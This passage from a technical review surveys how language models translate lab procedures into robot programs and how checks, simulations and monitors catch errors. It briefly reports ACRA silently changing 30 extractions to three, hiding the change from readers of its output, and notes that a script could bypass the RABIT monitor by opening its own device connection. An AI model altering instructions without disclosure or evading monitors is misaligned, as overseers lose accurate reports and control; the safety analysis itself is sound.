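| SLL | Embedded in the Wolfram Language | Anything the host can express | Experiment functions, then Emerald's systems | Technicians and automated instruments |
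| Autoprotocol | Stand-alone data format (JSON) | One fixed sequence | The laboratory that receives the file | Mainly automated instruments |
| LabOP | Stand-alone data format (linked data) | Loops, branches and parallel steps | Validation software, then the target system | Robots or people |
| Aquarium | Embedded in Ruby | Anything the host can express | The laboratory's software and its technicians | Technicians |
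| BioCoder | Embedded in C++ | Anything the host can express | The C++ compiler, then the person reading the instructions | Mainly people |

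## How language models write laboratory programs

A language model learns a programming language from examples, and the internet contains a great deal of Python but very little XDL. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to convert ten chemistry procedures into XDL without telling it what XDL was. It failed on all ten, mostly just rewording the text. Systems that write laboratory programs therefore usually give the model the language's documentation and check what it writes.

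### Write, check, correct

The usual method starts with a prompt that contains the language's documentation, which lists its steps and their settings, followed by the procedure in English. The prompt can also list the equipment and chemicals that the program may use. The model writes a program, and a checker made of ordinary code looks for errors. Each time it finds any, the model gets the program back with a list of the errors and tries again.

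For the salt task, a first draft might include these lines:

```
<Add vessel="flask" reagent="sodium chloride" quantity="5 g" />
<Heat vessel="flask" temp="40 °C" />
<Filter vessel="sieve" />
```

The checker would return something like this:

```
Add: "quantity" is not an allowed property
Heat: there is no such step
Filter: "sieve" is not in the hardware list
```

The model would then change "quantity" to "mass", "Heat" to "HeatChill" and "sieve" to "funnel". The second check might find that HeatChill also needs a time, an error the checker could not have detected while the step had the wrong name.

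Skreta and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, called their version CLAIRify. Its algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
program = model(documentation, task)
errors  = checker(program)
while errors and attempts < 10:
    program = model(documentation, task, program, errors)
    errors  = checker(program)
```

In a small test on ten procedures, more detailed feedback helped the model write valid programs. It never succeeded when told only that its last program was wrong. A list of the latest errors raised the success rate to 30%, and a list of all errors so far raised it to 50%. When the prompt included both the faulty program and its errors, all ten succeeded.

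On a larger set of 108 procedures, the checker found 642 errors. Nearly half (306) were missing settings, and another 174 were settings that the step does not have. Only 21 were actions that do not exist in XDL. GPT-3 mostly picked real steps from the documentation but often got the details wrong. On average, a procedure went through the checker 2.6 times.

### CLAIRify and SynthReader

The Toronto team compared CLAIRify with SynthReader, the rule-based translator that Mehr and colleagues had introduced with XDL. One test set had 108 research procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, all under 1,000 characters because GPT-3 could not take long prompts. A second set had 40 simple instructions for experiments with edible household chemicals.

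| Test | CLAIRify | SynthReader |
|---|---|---|
| Research procedures converted | 105 of 108 | 92 of 108 |
| Research procedures for which chemists preferred its program | 75 | 13 |
| Household procedures converted | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The chemists rated the two programs equally good for the other 20 research procedures. A conversion counted as a success if it produced a program with some content and no fatal error, so the first and last rows are weak evidence of whether the chemistry was right.

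SynthReader performed worse than CLAIRify mainly because it ignores text that doesn't match any of its patterns. One procedure called for adding an amino acid to "a mixture of KOH, water and THF" and gave an amount for each. SynthReader treated the whole phrase as the name of a single reagent, while CLAIRify wrote a separate addition for each chemical. The household instructions were short commands, unlike the prose of a chemistry journal, and SynthReader could not process them.

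However, CLAIRify chose the wrong action more often. It reused vessels without washing them, and it translated drying a solution over magnesium sulphate as an ordinary Dry step, which is a different operation. When a recipe called for heating until the mixture turned white, it wrote "until it becomes white" as the time. The chemists who compared the programs seemed to mind missing steps more than wrong ones. For a robot that runs the file without a chemist's corrections, wrong steps may be worse.

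### ACRA's agents and checks

The Glasgow group's own system, ACRA (Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents), starts from a whole document rather than a single procedure. Pagel and colleagues published it in April 2026, but it runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed, so its success rates are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

ACRA divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first reads a paper in pieces and collects its procedures, chemical names and analytical data. The second fills gaps in each procedure and classifies the procedure as ready to run, a general template or missing essential information. The third writes the XDL, and the fourth compares the XDL with the original text.

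The second agent can fill gaps using a public database of chemicals, a table of solvents and notes on what chemists leave unsaid. The team wrote the notes by annotating five procedures in detail. The agent can also ask a chemist a question and save the answer for later.

Many published procedures have gaps. ACRA extracted 717 procedures from one group of papers and classed 427 as ready to run, 89 as templates and 201 as incomplete. These figures are rough, because the agent's classification was right for only about two thirds of the 39 procedures the researchers checked by hand. Most of the mistakes involved unclear references to a chemical or to general instructions elsewhere in the paper.

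Each program then has to pass three checks:

1. A parser looks for errors of form, bad units and missing hardware or reagents. The team modified it to report every error at once, so the model can correct them together.
2. The fourth agent looks for steps that are missing or out of order.
3. A simulation runs the program on a model of a particular robot and reports problems such as a temperature or stirring speed outside its range.

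Errors from any check go back to the agent that writes the XDL, which gets up to six attempts. In the main test, ACRA translated three random samples of 50 procedures from CLAIRify's research set. That set has little more than 100 procedures, so some must have appeared more than once. ACRA produced valid XDL for 149 of the 150 (99.33%), and 142 (94.67%) passed all three checks. The other seven valid programs failed a later check after all the attempts. A system that only parsed its output would have accepted them.

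The share of correct programs may be lower than the 94.67% pass rate, because GPT-4o both writes the XDL and checks whether it matches the text. The simulation also cannot detect a temperature that is permitted but wrong.

ACRA also learns from earlier work without any retraining. Each prompt includes the five most similar procedures that it has already translated, together with their XDL. The team measured the value of this and of the other sources by removing them:

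| Information available | Passed every check |
|---|---|
| All sources, starting with 62 earlier translations | 70 of 75 |
| No translations at the start, but new ones added | 68 of 75 |
| No earlier translations at all | 67 of 75 |
| No outside sources of any kind | 64 of 75 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the earlier translations account for only three of the 75 procedures, which could be chance. Even without any outside sources, 74 of the 75 programs were valid XDL, so the documentation and error messages seem to be the main reason the code is valid.

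The choice of model mattered much more. The team replaced GPT-4o with two open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and neither produced any valid XDL. These results, including those for GPT-4o, come from an earlier generation of models.

### Six syntheses

Pagel and colleagues ran six of ACRA's programs on real robots. Four ran on a Chemputer and came from two English procedures, one German procedure and a research article about sugars. The programs for the English procedures had 23 and 20 steps, and both made their products, as did the German one.

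The article on sugars yielded five procedures. ACRA correctly set aside two as general templates, and the team chose one of the others, which makes a glucose derivative. The robot ran the 22-step program, but none of the starting material reacted. To find out whether the translation had caused the failure, a chemist repeated the synthesis with different hardware, following the published text closely. It still did not work without substantial changes, so the team classified the procedure as not reproducible.

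This failure is arguably the most useful of the six results, since ACRA is meant to check the literature. But a chemist had to interpret it, because a robot's report of "no product" doesn't show whether the recipe or its translation was at fault.

The last two programs ran on an Opentrons OT-2, a commercial liquid-handling robot that supports only some XDL steps. The team adapted ACRA by cutting the documentation down to those steps, and both syntheses gave good yields. Changing a planner's vocabulary this way takes little work, but the model can still write unsupported steps, so other software has to reject them.

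### When the text and the language don't match

XDL lacked steps for lifting a flask and adjusting pH, so ACRA substituted a cooler oil bath and an estimated volume of acid or base. It also marked the pH instruction as one it could not carry out exactly.

Vague instructions needed a similar decision. The robot needs a number, so when the text doesn't give one, somebody has to guess. "Dropwise", for example, became a transfer lasting ten minutes. Pagel and colleagues judge from the syntheses that most of these guesses were chemically reasonable.

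ACRA also changed an instruction that it could have followed. The procedure for the glucose derivative called for 30 extractions with 20 mL of solvent, and ACRA changed the number to three. Nobody had told it to look for such mistakes. It relied on the rest of the paper and on earlier translations, in which three extractions are normal.

The correction from 30 extractions to three was probably right. It is unlikely to have caused the failed synthesis, because the starting material had not reacted and extraction only separates the product after the reaction. But some compounds dissolve so poorly in the extracting solvent that they do need many extractions. Someone who reads only the finished XDL will see an instruction to extract three times and won't know that the source specified 30.

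### Giving the model less to write

Newer systems tend to have the model write something simpler than the final machine file. Ordinary code then adds the details, much as the XDL compiler does.

Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *AutoLabs* for a large liquid-handling robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The model writes each step in a short standard format, and fixed rules convert the steps into the robot's long XML file. The team found that this conversion was perfectly accurate, whereas a model writing the file itself would use many more tokens and might make errors.

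That left errors in the experiment's design. The researchers tried 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, with ten runs each. The experiments ranged from calibration samples to reactions timed across several plates. They compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the harder experiments, using o3-mini throughout cut the errors in chemical amounts by 75% with a single agent and by 83% with several. In the best configuration, the typical error was about 3% of the range of amounts in the experiment.

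One experiment used a stock solution of 1% ethylene carbonate in another solvent. GPT-4o treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate, so its amounts were badly wrong. Calculation tools did not always help. In another experiment, the model had a function for working out concentrations but entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". A program with either mistake can still be valid, because the format does not specify how much of a chemical the experiment needs.

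AutoLabs also reviews its own steps. A review using a list of specific questions, such as whether each chemical has its own step, corrected the procedure better than an open-ended review did. The open-ended review was better at correcting amounts and reduced the error by more than half in most configurations, but the reviewer was always a reasoning model, which may explain much of its advantage.

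In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one model to write and a different one to review. They worked with 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test that uses antibodies to detect a substance in a plate of small wells. The first model rewrites the protocol in a fixed structure that separates the user's tasks from the robot's. Rules then turn the robot's tasks into device commands, so one instruction to wash the wells four times becomes 34 commands. The second model compares the result with the original and can send it back, for up to three attempts in total.

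The researchers tested seven writers with three reviewers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, accuracy changed as follows:

| Writer | Before review | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | About 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | About 0.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | About 0.13 |

The score is the share of settings and commands that were correct, with a penalty for unnecessary ones. The scores hardly changed with GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer, because both approved faulty drafts too easily.

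Choi and colleagues' results only weakly support their argument that a model should not review its own work. GPT-5 had almost nothing to correct in its own drafts, and Llama 4 Maverick was as lenient with other models' drafts as with its own. The results do show that a system's success can depend heavily on which model reviews the work, and that a model that writes excellent protocols can be poor at finding faults in them.

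*LabCompiler*, from October 2026, adds a stage that repairs the protocol before translation. A model looks for missing steps, wrong values, contradictions and vague instructions, and must leave everything else unchanged. If the evidence does not settle an ambiguity, the system leaves it for a person. This is more cautious than ACRA's policy, but it still depends on the model to detect when the evidence is insufficient.

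The developers tested the system on 2,000 biology protocols with one planted error each, and on 259 with real errors made by student teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition. Using lessons stored from 400 earlier repairs, it identified the type of error in about 77% of cases in both sets. It was less successful at repairing the errors, scoring 54 out of 100 for planted errors and 55.5 for real ones, on a scale where a partly correct repair earns half marks.

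After the repair, the system translates the protocol into 26 standard kinds of action. It groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 devices or to a person. In a test on 100 protocols, 74.7% of the groups went to a suitable device or correctly to a person. Of the groups meant for machines, 63.3% received code that passed the device's checks. Two language models rated how well the code preserved the intended experiment and gave it an average of 53.8 out of 100. Groups without runnable code counted as zero, so the code that did pass probably scored much higher.

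These rates are far below ACRA's 94.67%, but the task was harder. ACRA wrote for a robot chosen in advance, whereas this system had to choose among many devices and make choices that experts had deemed acceptable beforehand.

### Does a restricted interface make a planner worse?

An operator may worry that limiting what a planner can write will also make it less competent. A direct test would give one model the same laboratory tasks once with fixed function calls, once with a restricted language and once with general code. None of the studies described here makes this full comparison, but three keep the model the same while changing what it has to write or how it goes about the task.

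*El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs quantum chemistry calculations of molecular properties rather than laboratory experiments. Its workflows are typed graphs in which each node is an operation and the connections determine which operations can follow it. After a frequency calculation, for example, the model can choose one of three further calculations or stop. It must also supply inputs of the right type, such as a positive whole number for the maximum number of steps, and software checks them before the calculation starts. The graph therefore restricts vocabulary, parameter values and control flow.

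| Study | Model | More restricted version | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Structured protocol, then fixed rules | Model writes device commands | Restricted version more accurate and faster |
| *LabCompiler* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Standard actions, then device code | Model used directly | 63.3% against 29.4% of machine tasks had code that passed |
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Typed graphs | The group's earlier multi-agent system | Scores of 90.9% and 88.3%; 404 against 1,827 seconds per task |

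In all three studies, the more restricted version did at least as well. The ELISA study gives the clearest comparison because it changed only how the device commands were produced. When GPT-5 wrote the commands directly, it broke rules about pipette tips and coordinates and put some commands in the wrong order. Commands produced by the fixed rules could not contain those mistakes because engineers had built their knowledge of the robot into the rules.

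The other comparisons changed several things at once. LabCompiler's developers found in a smaller test that grouping related actions before choosing a device raised the share of correct assignments from 61.2% to 72.9%. Part of LabCompiler's advantage therefore comes from grouping actions rather than from limiting the list of actions.

El Agente Gráfico replaced a team of agents with a single one, and requests to the model fell from 168 to nine per task. Much of the saving in time and money may come from that change. The two systems' scores differ only slightly, and humans graded the older system while GPT-4o graded the newer one. The agent could still run Python for other parts of a task, so the graphs did not confine it.

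There is less evidence about general code. In two runs, Bai and colleagues let GPT-5 write its own code for the calculations. It left out required scientific checks and used more tokens than the graph-based agent. Two runs with one model are too few to conclude that general code is worse, particularly as newer models are much better programmers.

The same group later had coding agents write the typed graphs themselves, for a task that involved collecting data on porous materials from papers. One agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, added a check that each crystal structure belonged to the material in the paper. The check later caught a mix-up that a second agent's program missed. But an agent that writes its own graph also decides which operations may follow which, so the graph makes its plan easier to inspect without limiting what it can do.

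For routine tasks, then, restricting the interface probably reduces accuracy only a little, and may improve it. This applies only to tasks the vocabulary covers. A study that tests only tasks its system can express will not measure how much the restriction limits the system on other tasks.

### From calculations to physical experiments

Results from computational chemistry apply best to laboratory synthesis for errors that software can catch before a run. A missing setting, a value of the wrong type or an operation in a forbidden place is the same kind of mistake in a calculation as in a synthesis, and the same checks can catch it in both.

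Repeated attempts are much less practical in a laboratory than in computational work. With El Agente Gráfico, GPT-5 met the criteria for a correct answer in 82% of runs. The chance of at least one success in three runs was 99%, but the chance of three successes was only 54%. Someone doing calculations can run a task three times and keep the result that passes a check. In a laboratory, each failed attempt uses reagents and hours of robot time, and may leave something in the flask that a person has to deal with.

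Results are also usually harder to check at the bench. After El Agente Gráfico optimises a molecule's shape, another calculation can confirm that the structure is stable, and the graph includes a repair step if it is not. A chemist who wants to know what is in a flask has to take a sample and analyse it. The time and money saved would matter less too. The typed graphs saved about 24 minutes and $3.75 per task, which would hardly matter in a synthesis that takes a day and a half.

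These systems have had few physical tests. A robot arm ran CLAIRify's programs to change the colour of red cabbage juice with vinegar and with baking soda, and to make lemonade. ACRA's six syntheses are a much stronger test because they involved real reactions and the team checked the purity of the products. LabCompiler's published results include no laboratory experiments.

Choi and colleagues ran two protocols on their robot. The first dispensed liquid into the correct wells, and the second measured protein in five serum samples by comparing their colour with that of five standards of known concentration. Both programs passed review at the first attempt and ran to the end, but the reported concentrations do not fit the reported measurements. A straight line fitted to the five standards gives roughly 13 to 16 micrograms per millilitre for the samples, while the paper gives 2.2 to 4.5. The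 gap is the same for every sample, so the differences between samples are unaffected, and the mistake may lie in the calculation rather than the robot's work.

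## What checks before a run catch and miss

A program can pass its review and still lead to doubtful results, as happened with Choi and colleagues' protein measurement. A check only compares a program with specific information, such as a language's grammar, a heater's maximum temperature or a list of chemicals that react dangerously, so it misses any mistake that doesn't conflict with that information.

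Even so, the main safety advantage of a laboratory language over separate function calls is that these checks can cover the whole program before any equipment moves.

### Eight layers of checking

A laboratory can check a program in layers, starting with the cheapest. Most of the examples below use the salt task.

| Check | What it uses | An error it rejects | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
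| Parsing | The language's grammar | A tag that never closes | Filtering before adding the water |
| Units and required fields | The definition of each step | A temperature of "40 mL" | 90 °C typed instead of 40 °C |
| Declared vessels and reagents | The lists at the top of the file | Adding "brine", which is not on the list | Adding the wrong one of two listed reagents |
| Device ranges | Each device's limits | 400 °C on a heater that reaches 300 °C | Heating an open flask of water to 140 °C |
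| Simulation on the hardware graph | Connections, capacities and starting volumes | Moving liquid between two vessels with no route | A bottle with the wrong contents |
| Simulation of robot movement | 3D models of the robots and the bench | An arm pushing a plate into a closed machine | Salt that has not dissolved |
| Hazard rules | Substances and known dangers | Pouring acid into bleach | A danger that nobody has written a rule for |
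| Human reading | The program, its source and the reader's knowledge | A missing step that the chemistry needs | A detail the reader overlooks |

In ACRA, the parser covers the first three checks, and the simulation covers device limits. Pagel and colleagues warn that these checks help confirm that a program can run but do not guarantee that it is complete or accurate.

### The methanol program

In the test without outside sources, one of ACRA's translations passed validation even though the model had set too high a temperature for refluxing a solution in methanol. Refluxing means boiling a liquid under a condenser, which cools the vapour and returns it to the flask.

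Suppose the step looked like this, with an invented temperature:

```
<HeatChill vessel="flask" temp="100 °C" time="2 h" stir="true" />
```

An XDL step that heats a flask of methanol to 100 °C can pass the checks before a run, even though methanol boils at about 65 °C. HeatChill is an XDL step, 100 °C is a well-formed temperature, the flask is in the hardware list, and the temperature is within range if the heater can reach 300 °C. None of these checks uses methanol's boiling point. Comparing the XDL with the source text may not help either, because a recipe that just says "reflux" gives no temperature to compare.

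In an open flask, the methanol would stay near 65 °C and boil harder. The condenser might not return all the vapour, which is toxic and flammable, and the flask could boil dry. In a sealed vessel, methanol at 100 °C would reach about three and a half times atmospheric pressure.

ACRA normally uses a solvent table that includes boiling points, which makes a wrong temperature less likely. However, the simulation still checks temperatures against the robot's limits rather than the solvent's.

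To apply a rule about boiling points, the software would have to track what is in each vessel and allow for pressure and mixtures. The rule would also need exceptions, because distillation boils a liquid on purpose, and chemists often set a heating bath somewhat above the solvent's boiling point. Without those exceptions, the rule would reject many ordinary procedures.

### Simulating the robots' movements

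The Chemputer mostly moves liquids through tubes. In laboratories where robot arms carry plates between machines, a program can also fail because something is in the way. Hsu and colleagues built PRISM to find such errors with a digital twin, a 3D copy of the laboratory in which simulated robots follow the same commands as the real ones. PRISM's programs are lists of robot actions and are not written in XDL.

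Ordinary software first checks that each program names real robots and actions and supplies the required settings. The twin then reports unexpected collisions, positions an arm cannot reach, and plates missing when an arm tries to pick them up.

In tests published in January 2026, six language models each wrote a program for PCR, a method of copying DNA. The correct program had 18 robot actions. GPT-5's program had no mistakes. The other five programs didn't open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, or the plate reader, which measures them, before inserting a plate. The five models corrected their programs using the twin's error messages, and all had a physically possible version by the third simulation.

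One of those versions would still have given useless results because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the reader measures it. PRISM missed the error because it does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, and a sealed plate fits into the reader without a collision. A researcher found the omission.

The team also tried replacing the simulation with self-review. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that ended with two plates in the same reader. The model found and fixed that conflict, then fixed another that its correction had caused, and declared the program ready. But the program still pushed plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way round. This was a single trial with a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about how well current models can review their own work.

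### Valid, faithful and safe

The methanol program and the program with the sealed plate were both valid, meaning they followed the rules of their format and the robot could run them. A program is faithful if it does what the source procedure describes, and safe if running it is unlikely to cause harm.

A program can have some of these properties without the others. A salt program that filters before adding the water is valid and harmless but unfaithful. A perfect translation of a recipe with a dangerous misprint is valid and faithful but unsafe. When ACRA changed 30 extractions to three, it made the program less faithful but probably more sensible.

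Tests of *LabCompiler* give a rough measure of how closely code that passes a device's checks follows the intended experiment. Its code passed for 63.3% of tasks, and its average fidelity score was 53.8 out of 100, with tasks that had no runnable code scored as zero. If both figures cover the same tasks, the code that passed scored about 85 on average. By the same calculation, code that Claude Opus 5 wrote directly scored about 92 when it passed, but it passed for only 50.4% of tasks. Most of the runnable code was therefore close to the intended experiment, but some errors got past the device's checks. Neither the pass rate nor the fidelity score measures safety.

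*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a model's skill with language and its understanding of the physical world. A trained chemist recognises the early signs of a reaction running out of control and responds to them, but a model can write flawless XDL for the same reaction without being able to do either.

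### Rules about mistakes and hazards

Developers can catch mistakes in valid programs by writing rules about the experiment itself. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 such rules for common biology procedures on the Opentrons OT-2, which runs Python programs. One requires a fresh pipette tip between a sample that contains DNA and a control that should contain none, because a trace of DNA would spoil the control. Rules like this protect the results more than the people in the laboratory.

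A language model reads the Python program along with a set of written rules and reports any violations. The team tested five models on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five models caught every planted error. They also flagged two official Opentrons tutorial scripts that the team had labelled correct, and both did contain a real mistake. On the nine programs that were actually correct, each model raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them.

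The perfect detection rate applies only to known kinds of mistake, because every planted error broke one of the 22 rules.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with hazards. It turns safety rules written in English into monitors that test each action before a robot carries it out. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the monitor looks up what the destination container already holds and blocks the transfer if the two would mix.

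LabGuard was tested only in simulation. In a set of 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios, it caught 41 of the unsafe ones. When people encoded the rules by hand, the monitors caught 54. The other 16 needed checks that LabGuard lacks, such as tracking the heat from a reaction, so translating the rules better would not have caught them. The paper also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, but this compares two versions of the model that translates the rules and does not measure the benefit of having monitors.

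| Checker | Test material | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, simple pattern matching | 24 Python programs | 10 of 15 | 2 |
| AEGIS, rules and a language model | The same programs | 15 of 15 | 1 to 3 |
| LabGuard, rules translated by a model | 100 simulated scenarios | 41 of 70 | 7 |
| LabGuard, rules encoded by people | The same scenarios | 54 of 70 | 4 |

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden if serious errors are rare. Suppose one program in 100 contains an error, and a checker catches it but also flags one in nine of the correct programs, as the best versions of AEGIS did. The laboratory would get about 11 false alarms for every real error, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. The AEGIS figure comes from only nine correct programs, so the true rate could be quite different.

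### Proving that something cannot happen

Formal verification goes further than testing because it proves mathematically that a program has some property in every possible run. A laboratory might want to prove, for example, that a program never mixes acid with bleach. No method can settle such questions exactly for every program in a Turing complete language, but software can give a cautious answer.

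One way to check for dangerous mixtures is to list every substance that could reach each vessel, on any branch and after any number of loops. If acid and bleach never appear in the same vessel's list, no run can mix them there. If they appear together, the check raises an alarm, which may be false because the robot might empty and wash the vessel in between. The method catches every dangerous pair in its table as long as the bottles are labeled correctly. It would miss the methanol error, which involves a single substance at the wrong temperature.

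Setty and colleagues name BioScript as the closest precedent in laboratory work. It is a language for microfluidic chips, which handle tiny amounts of liquid, and its software checks for unsafe mixing before a run. BioScript does not cover bench-scale work.

*Towards autonomous biology* (2026) introduces the Biology Protocol Language. Besides checking units and required fields, its compiler uses each reagent's declared physical form and tracks the state of every container, so it can reject physically impossible operations. A language model wrote programs from 300 published papers and corrected them using the compiler's error messages. The programs scored 95.1 for fidelity to the papers. This score measures translation, not how many dangerous programs the compiler would accept or how many good ones it would reject.

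### Reading by people and language models

A person can notice a problem that no rule covers, as the researcher did with the sealed plate. But the mistakes in the Opentrons tutorials show that people also miss errors in short programs that many others have read.

Language models can help with the reading. The developers of *LabCompiler* also gave their 2,000 protocols with planted errors to current models and asked them to identify the type of error:

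| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A critical step deleted | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| A value or reagent replaced | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| A clear instruction made vague | 48.2% | 47.4% |
| A contradiction between distant steps | 48.4% | 54.4% |

Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the test did not measure the rate of false alarms. The models were much worse at finding contradictions between distant steps than at finding deleted steps. Some of these contradictions are easier to catch when the protocol is written as a formal program. For example, if one step prepares enough solution for 8 samples and a later step uses enough for 12, a simulator that tracks volumes can report the shortage.

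### Checks that have to wait for the run

Conditions and sensor readings limit what anyone can check in advance. In the version of the salt program with a Measure step, the camera's reading determines whether the robot heats the flask. A checker can easily examine both outcomes before the run. But if a loop adds water until the salt dissolves, nobody knows the final volume beforehand.

If the loop has a maximum number of repeats, a checker can assume the loop reaches it, but the checker may then reject a program that would have stopped after three additions. Alternatively, software can check each addition just before it happens, using the current volume in the flask.

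Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe a monitor for a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. RABIT intercepts each command and checks its preconditions, such as that a machine's door is open before a robot arm reaches inside. After the command runs, RABIT compares the state the devices report with the expected state, and stops the experiment if they differ. It has 11 general rules, including one on maximum temperatures and stirring speeds, and four rules specific to the laboratory.

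RABIT detected every violation in tests the researchers designed to break each rule. It did worse when a colleague put bugs into the scripts as a careless programmer might. In one case, two robot arms collided and RABIT raised no alarm. Each arm used its own coordinates, and converting them to a shared system left an average error of 3 cm. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by giving each arm its own zone. The rule checks slowed the work by about 1.5%, but adding a simulation of the arm's path more than doubled the time.

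*LabEvolver* (2026), a system in which a language model plans the work, checks that each action is a well-formed request, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. The second check prevents a robot arm from taking the pH meter while still holding a test tube. If an action fails, the system halts and sends a report so that the planner can choose something else.

A run-time check is limited by its sensors. The OT-2 cannot detect whether its pipette has drawn up or released liquid, so AEGIS adds a camera pointed at the tip. In a test on recorded images, its anomaly detector caught 23 of 36 faults but also flagged six of ten normal cycles. A second model therefore has to confirm each alarm before the robot pauses.

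In live tests with red and yellow dye, AEGIS caught incomplete dispensing in three of five runs with each colour, and in all five when the second model examined every well. With water, it caught none of five, or one of five when the second model examined every well, because a clear liquid in a clear tip is hard to see. The robot took about 13 seconds to stop, by which time a fast reaction could be well under way.

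Stopping a run partway can also be dangerous. Wattoo and colleagues note that a halted arm might be left holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it. A check before the run avoids this problem because it rejects the program before anything has moved.

### The same checks for general code

Run-time monitors work nearly as well for general code as for a laboratory language. RABIT checks commands from Python scripts, and its rules apply however the script generated the command. But a monitor has to cover every route to the devices. RABIT intercepts commands inside the script, which is suitable for catching honest mistakes, but a script that opened its own connection to a device could probably bypass it.

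Checks before a run are harder with general code. A Python script can calculate temperatures and choose vessels while it runs, so there may be no fixed values to compare with a device's limits. AEGIS's simple pattern matching missed five of the 15 faulty programs, and finding four of those errors required following the code through loops and functions. In one kind of error, a loop reused a pipette tip because of a default setting that did not appear in the line of code. The language models could follow the code and caught these errors, but nobody had tried to hide them.

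A laboratory can recover some of the advantage by running the script on simulated devices and recording the commands. The recording is a plain list, which software can check just as it checks an Autoprotocol file. The robot then has to run the recording instead of the script, because the script might behave differently the second time.

This works only if the script does not need readings from the real experiment. If it does, the recording covers only one set of simulated readings, and different readings could lead to commands that nobody has checked. An XDL file with conditions can also branch on readings, but the expanded file contains every step that could run, so software can check each one against the device's limits in advance.

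## Limits set by reagents, equipment and people

Some limits lie outside the language, such as which bottles are attached to the robot. They apply equally whether the planner uses XDL, Python or single function calls, and whether or not anyone has checked the program. A planner can change a few of these limits by writing a program, while others require a person at the bench.

| Limit | Can the planner change it by writing a program? | Can it ask a person to change it? |
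|---|---|---|
| Reagents and amounts | Not on a Chemputer, except by making new substances from the stock; partly at some cloud laboratories | Yes |
| Modules | No | Yes |
| Mechanical interlocks | No | Yes, if the person is willing to reset or disable them |
| Device firmware | Only with direct access to the device | Yes |
| Hardware graph | Only with permission to edit the file | Yes |
| Approval of a run | Only with the approver's login | Yes |

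### Two robots with the same language

Suppose two robots have the same modules and run the same version of XDL. The first has three bottles, which contain water, salt solution and food dye. The second has 15 reagents and solvents, about as many as a six-valve Chemputer has room for once its modules have taken their connections. A planner submits this program, shown in simplified form, to both:

```
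Add     A, B and C to reactor
Heat    reactor to 70 °C for 15 min, with stirring
Add     water to reactor
Chill   reactor to 5 °C for 30 min
Filter  contents of reactor
```

On the first robot, A, B and C can only be the salt solution, the dye and more water, so the result is cold, coloured salt water, which runs through the filter. On the second robot, they could be salicylic acid, acetic anhydride and a little phosphoric acid. Crystals of aspirin then collect on the filter, as they do in many student laboratories.

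The planner can write as many programs for the first robot as for the second, but nearly all of the first robot's programs end in the same few results. Its three bottles hold water, salt and dye, which don't react with one another, and a program can choose ingredients from them in only seven ways (2<sup>3</sup> − 1). Apart from some charred dye if a flask boils dry, the robot can produce only water, salt and dye in various proportions, though it could still flood the bench or crack a flask.

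Fifteen reagent bottles give 32,767 combinations, and many of those react. Each product can then serve as an ingredient in the next reaction, so the list of possible substances grows. Swapping the reagents would change that list more than any change to XDL's vocabulary.

### What is in the bottles

Stock also limits the amount of product. Ten grams of salicylic acid can make at most 13 grams of aspirin, however many loops the program has. This limit works well only where serious harm requires a large quantity. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, consider the risk that someone might use a cloud laboratory to help develop chemical or biological weapons. They judge that large-scale production would very likely attract attention, but that small amounts might go unnoticed among other experimental products.

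A robot can use reagents it makes itself as well as those it is supplied with. In the 2024 work on blueprints, the Chemputer made its own catalysts and then used them to make 12 other compounds. An operator who wants to keep a substance away from a planner has to consider both which reagents are loaded and what can be made from them.

A planner can't connect a new bottle to a Chemputer by writing a program, but the program's reagents list works as a request for the chemist to connect one. The limit therefore depends on whether the chemist asks why the program needs the chemical.

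Laboratories with more automation still rely on people for setup and supplies. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and restocked it.

Cloud laboratories give a planner more materials to work with than a row of 15 bottles does. According to Brockmann and colleagues, customers can send in their own materials, have other companies supply them or use the provider's stock. At Emerald, Symbolic Lab Language has functions for managing samples as well as running experiments, so a planner can do some of this work in code.

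Researchers also want to remove this limit. Pagel and colleagues list reagent availability among the obstacles to fully autonomous synthesis. A system that ordered and loaded its own chemicals would remove that obstacle, but a person would no longer decide whether to connect each bottle.

### Modules and the Opentrons instruction set

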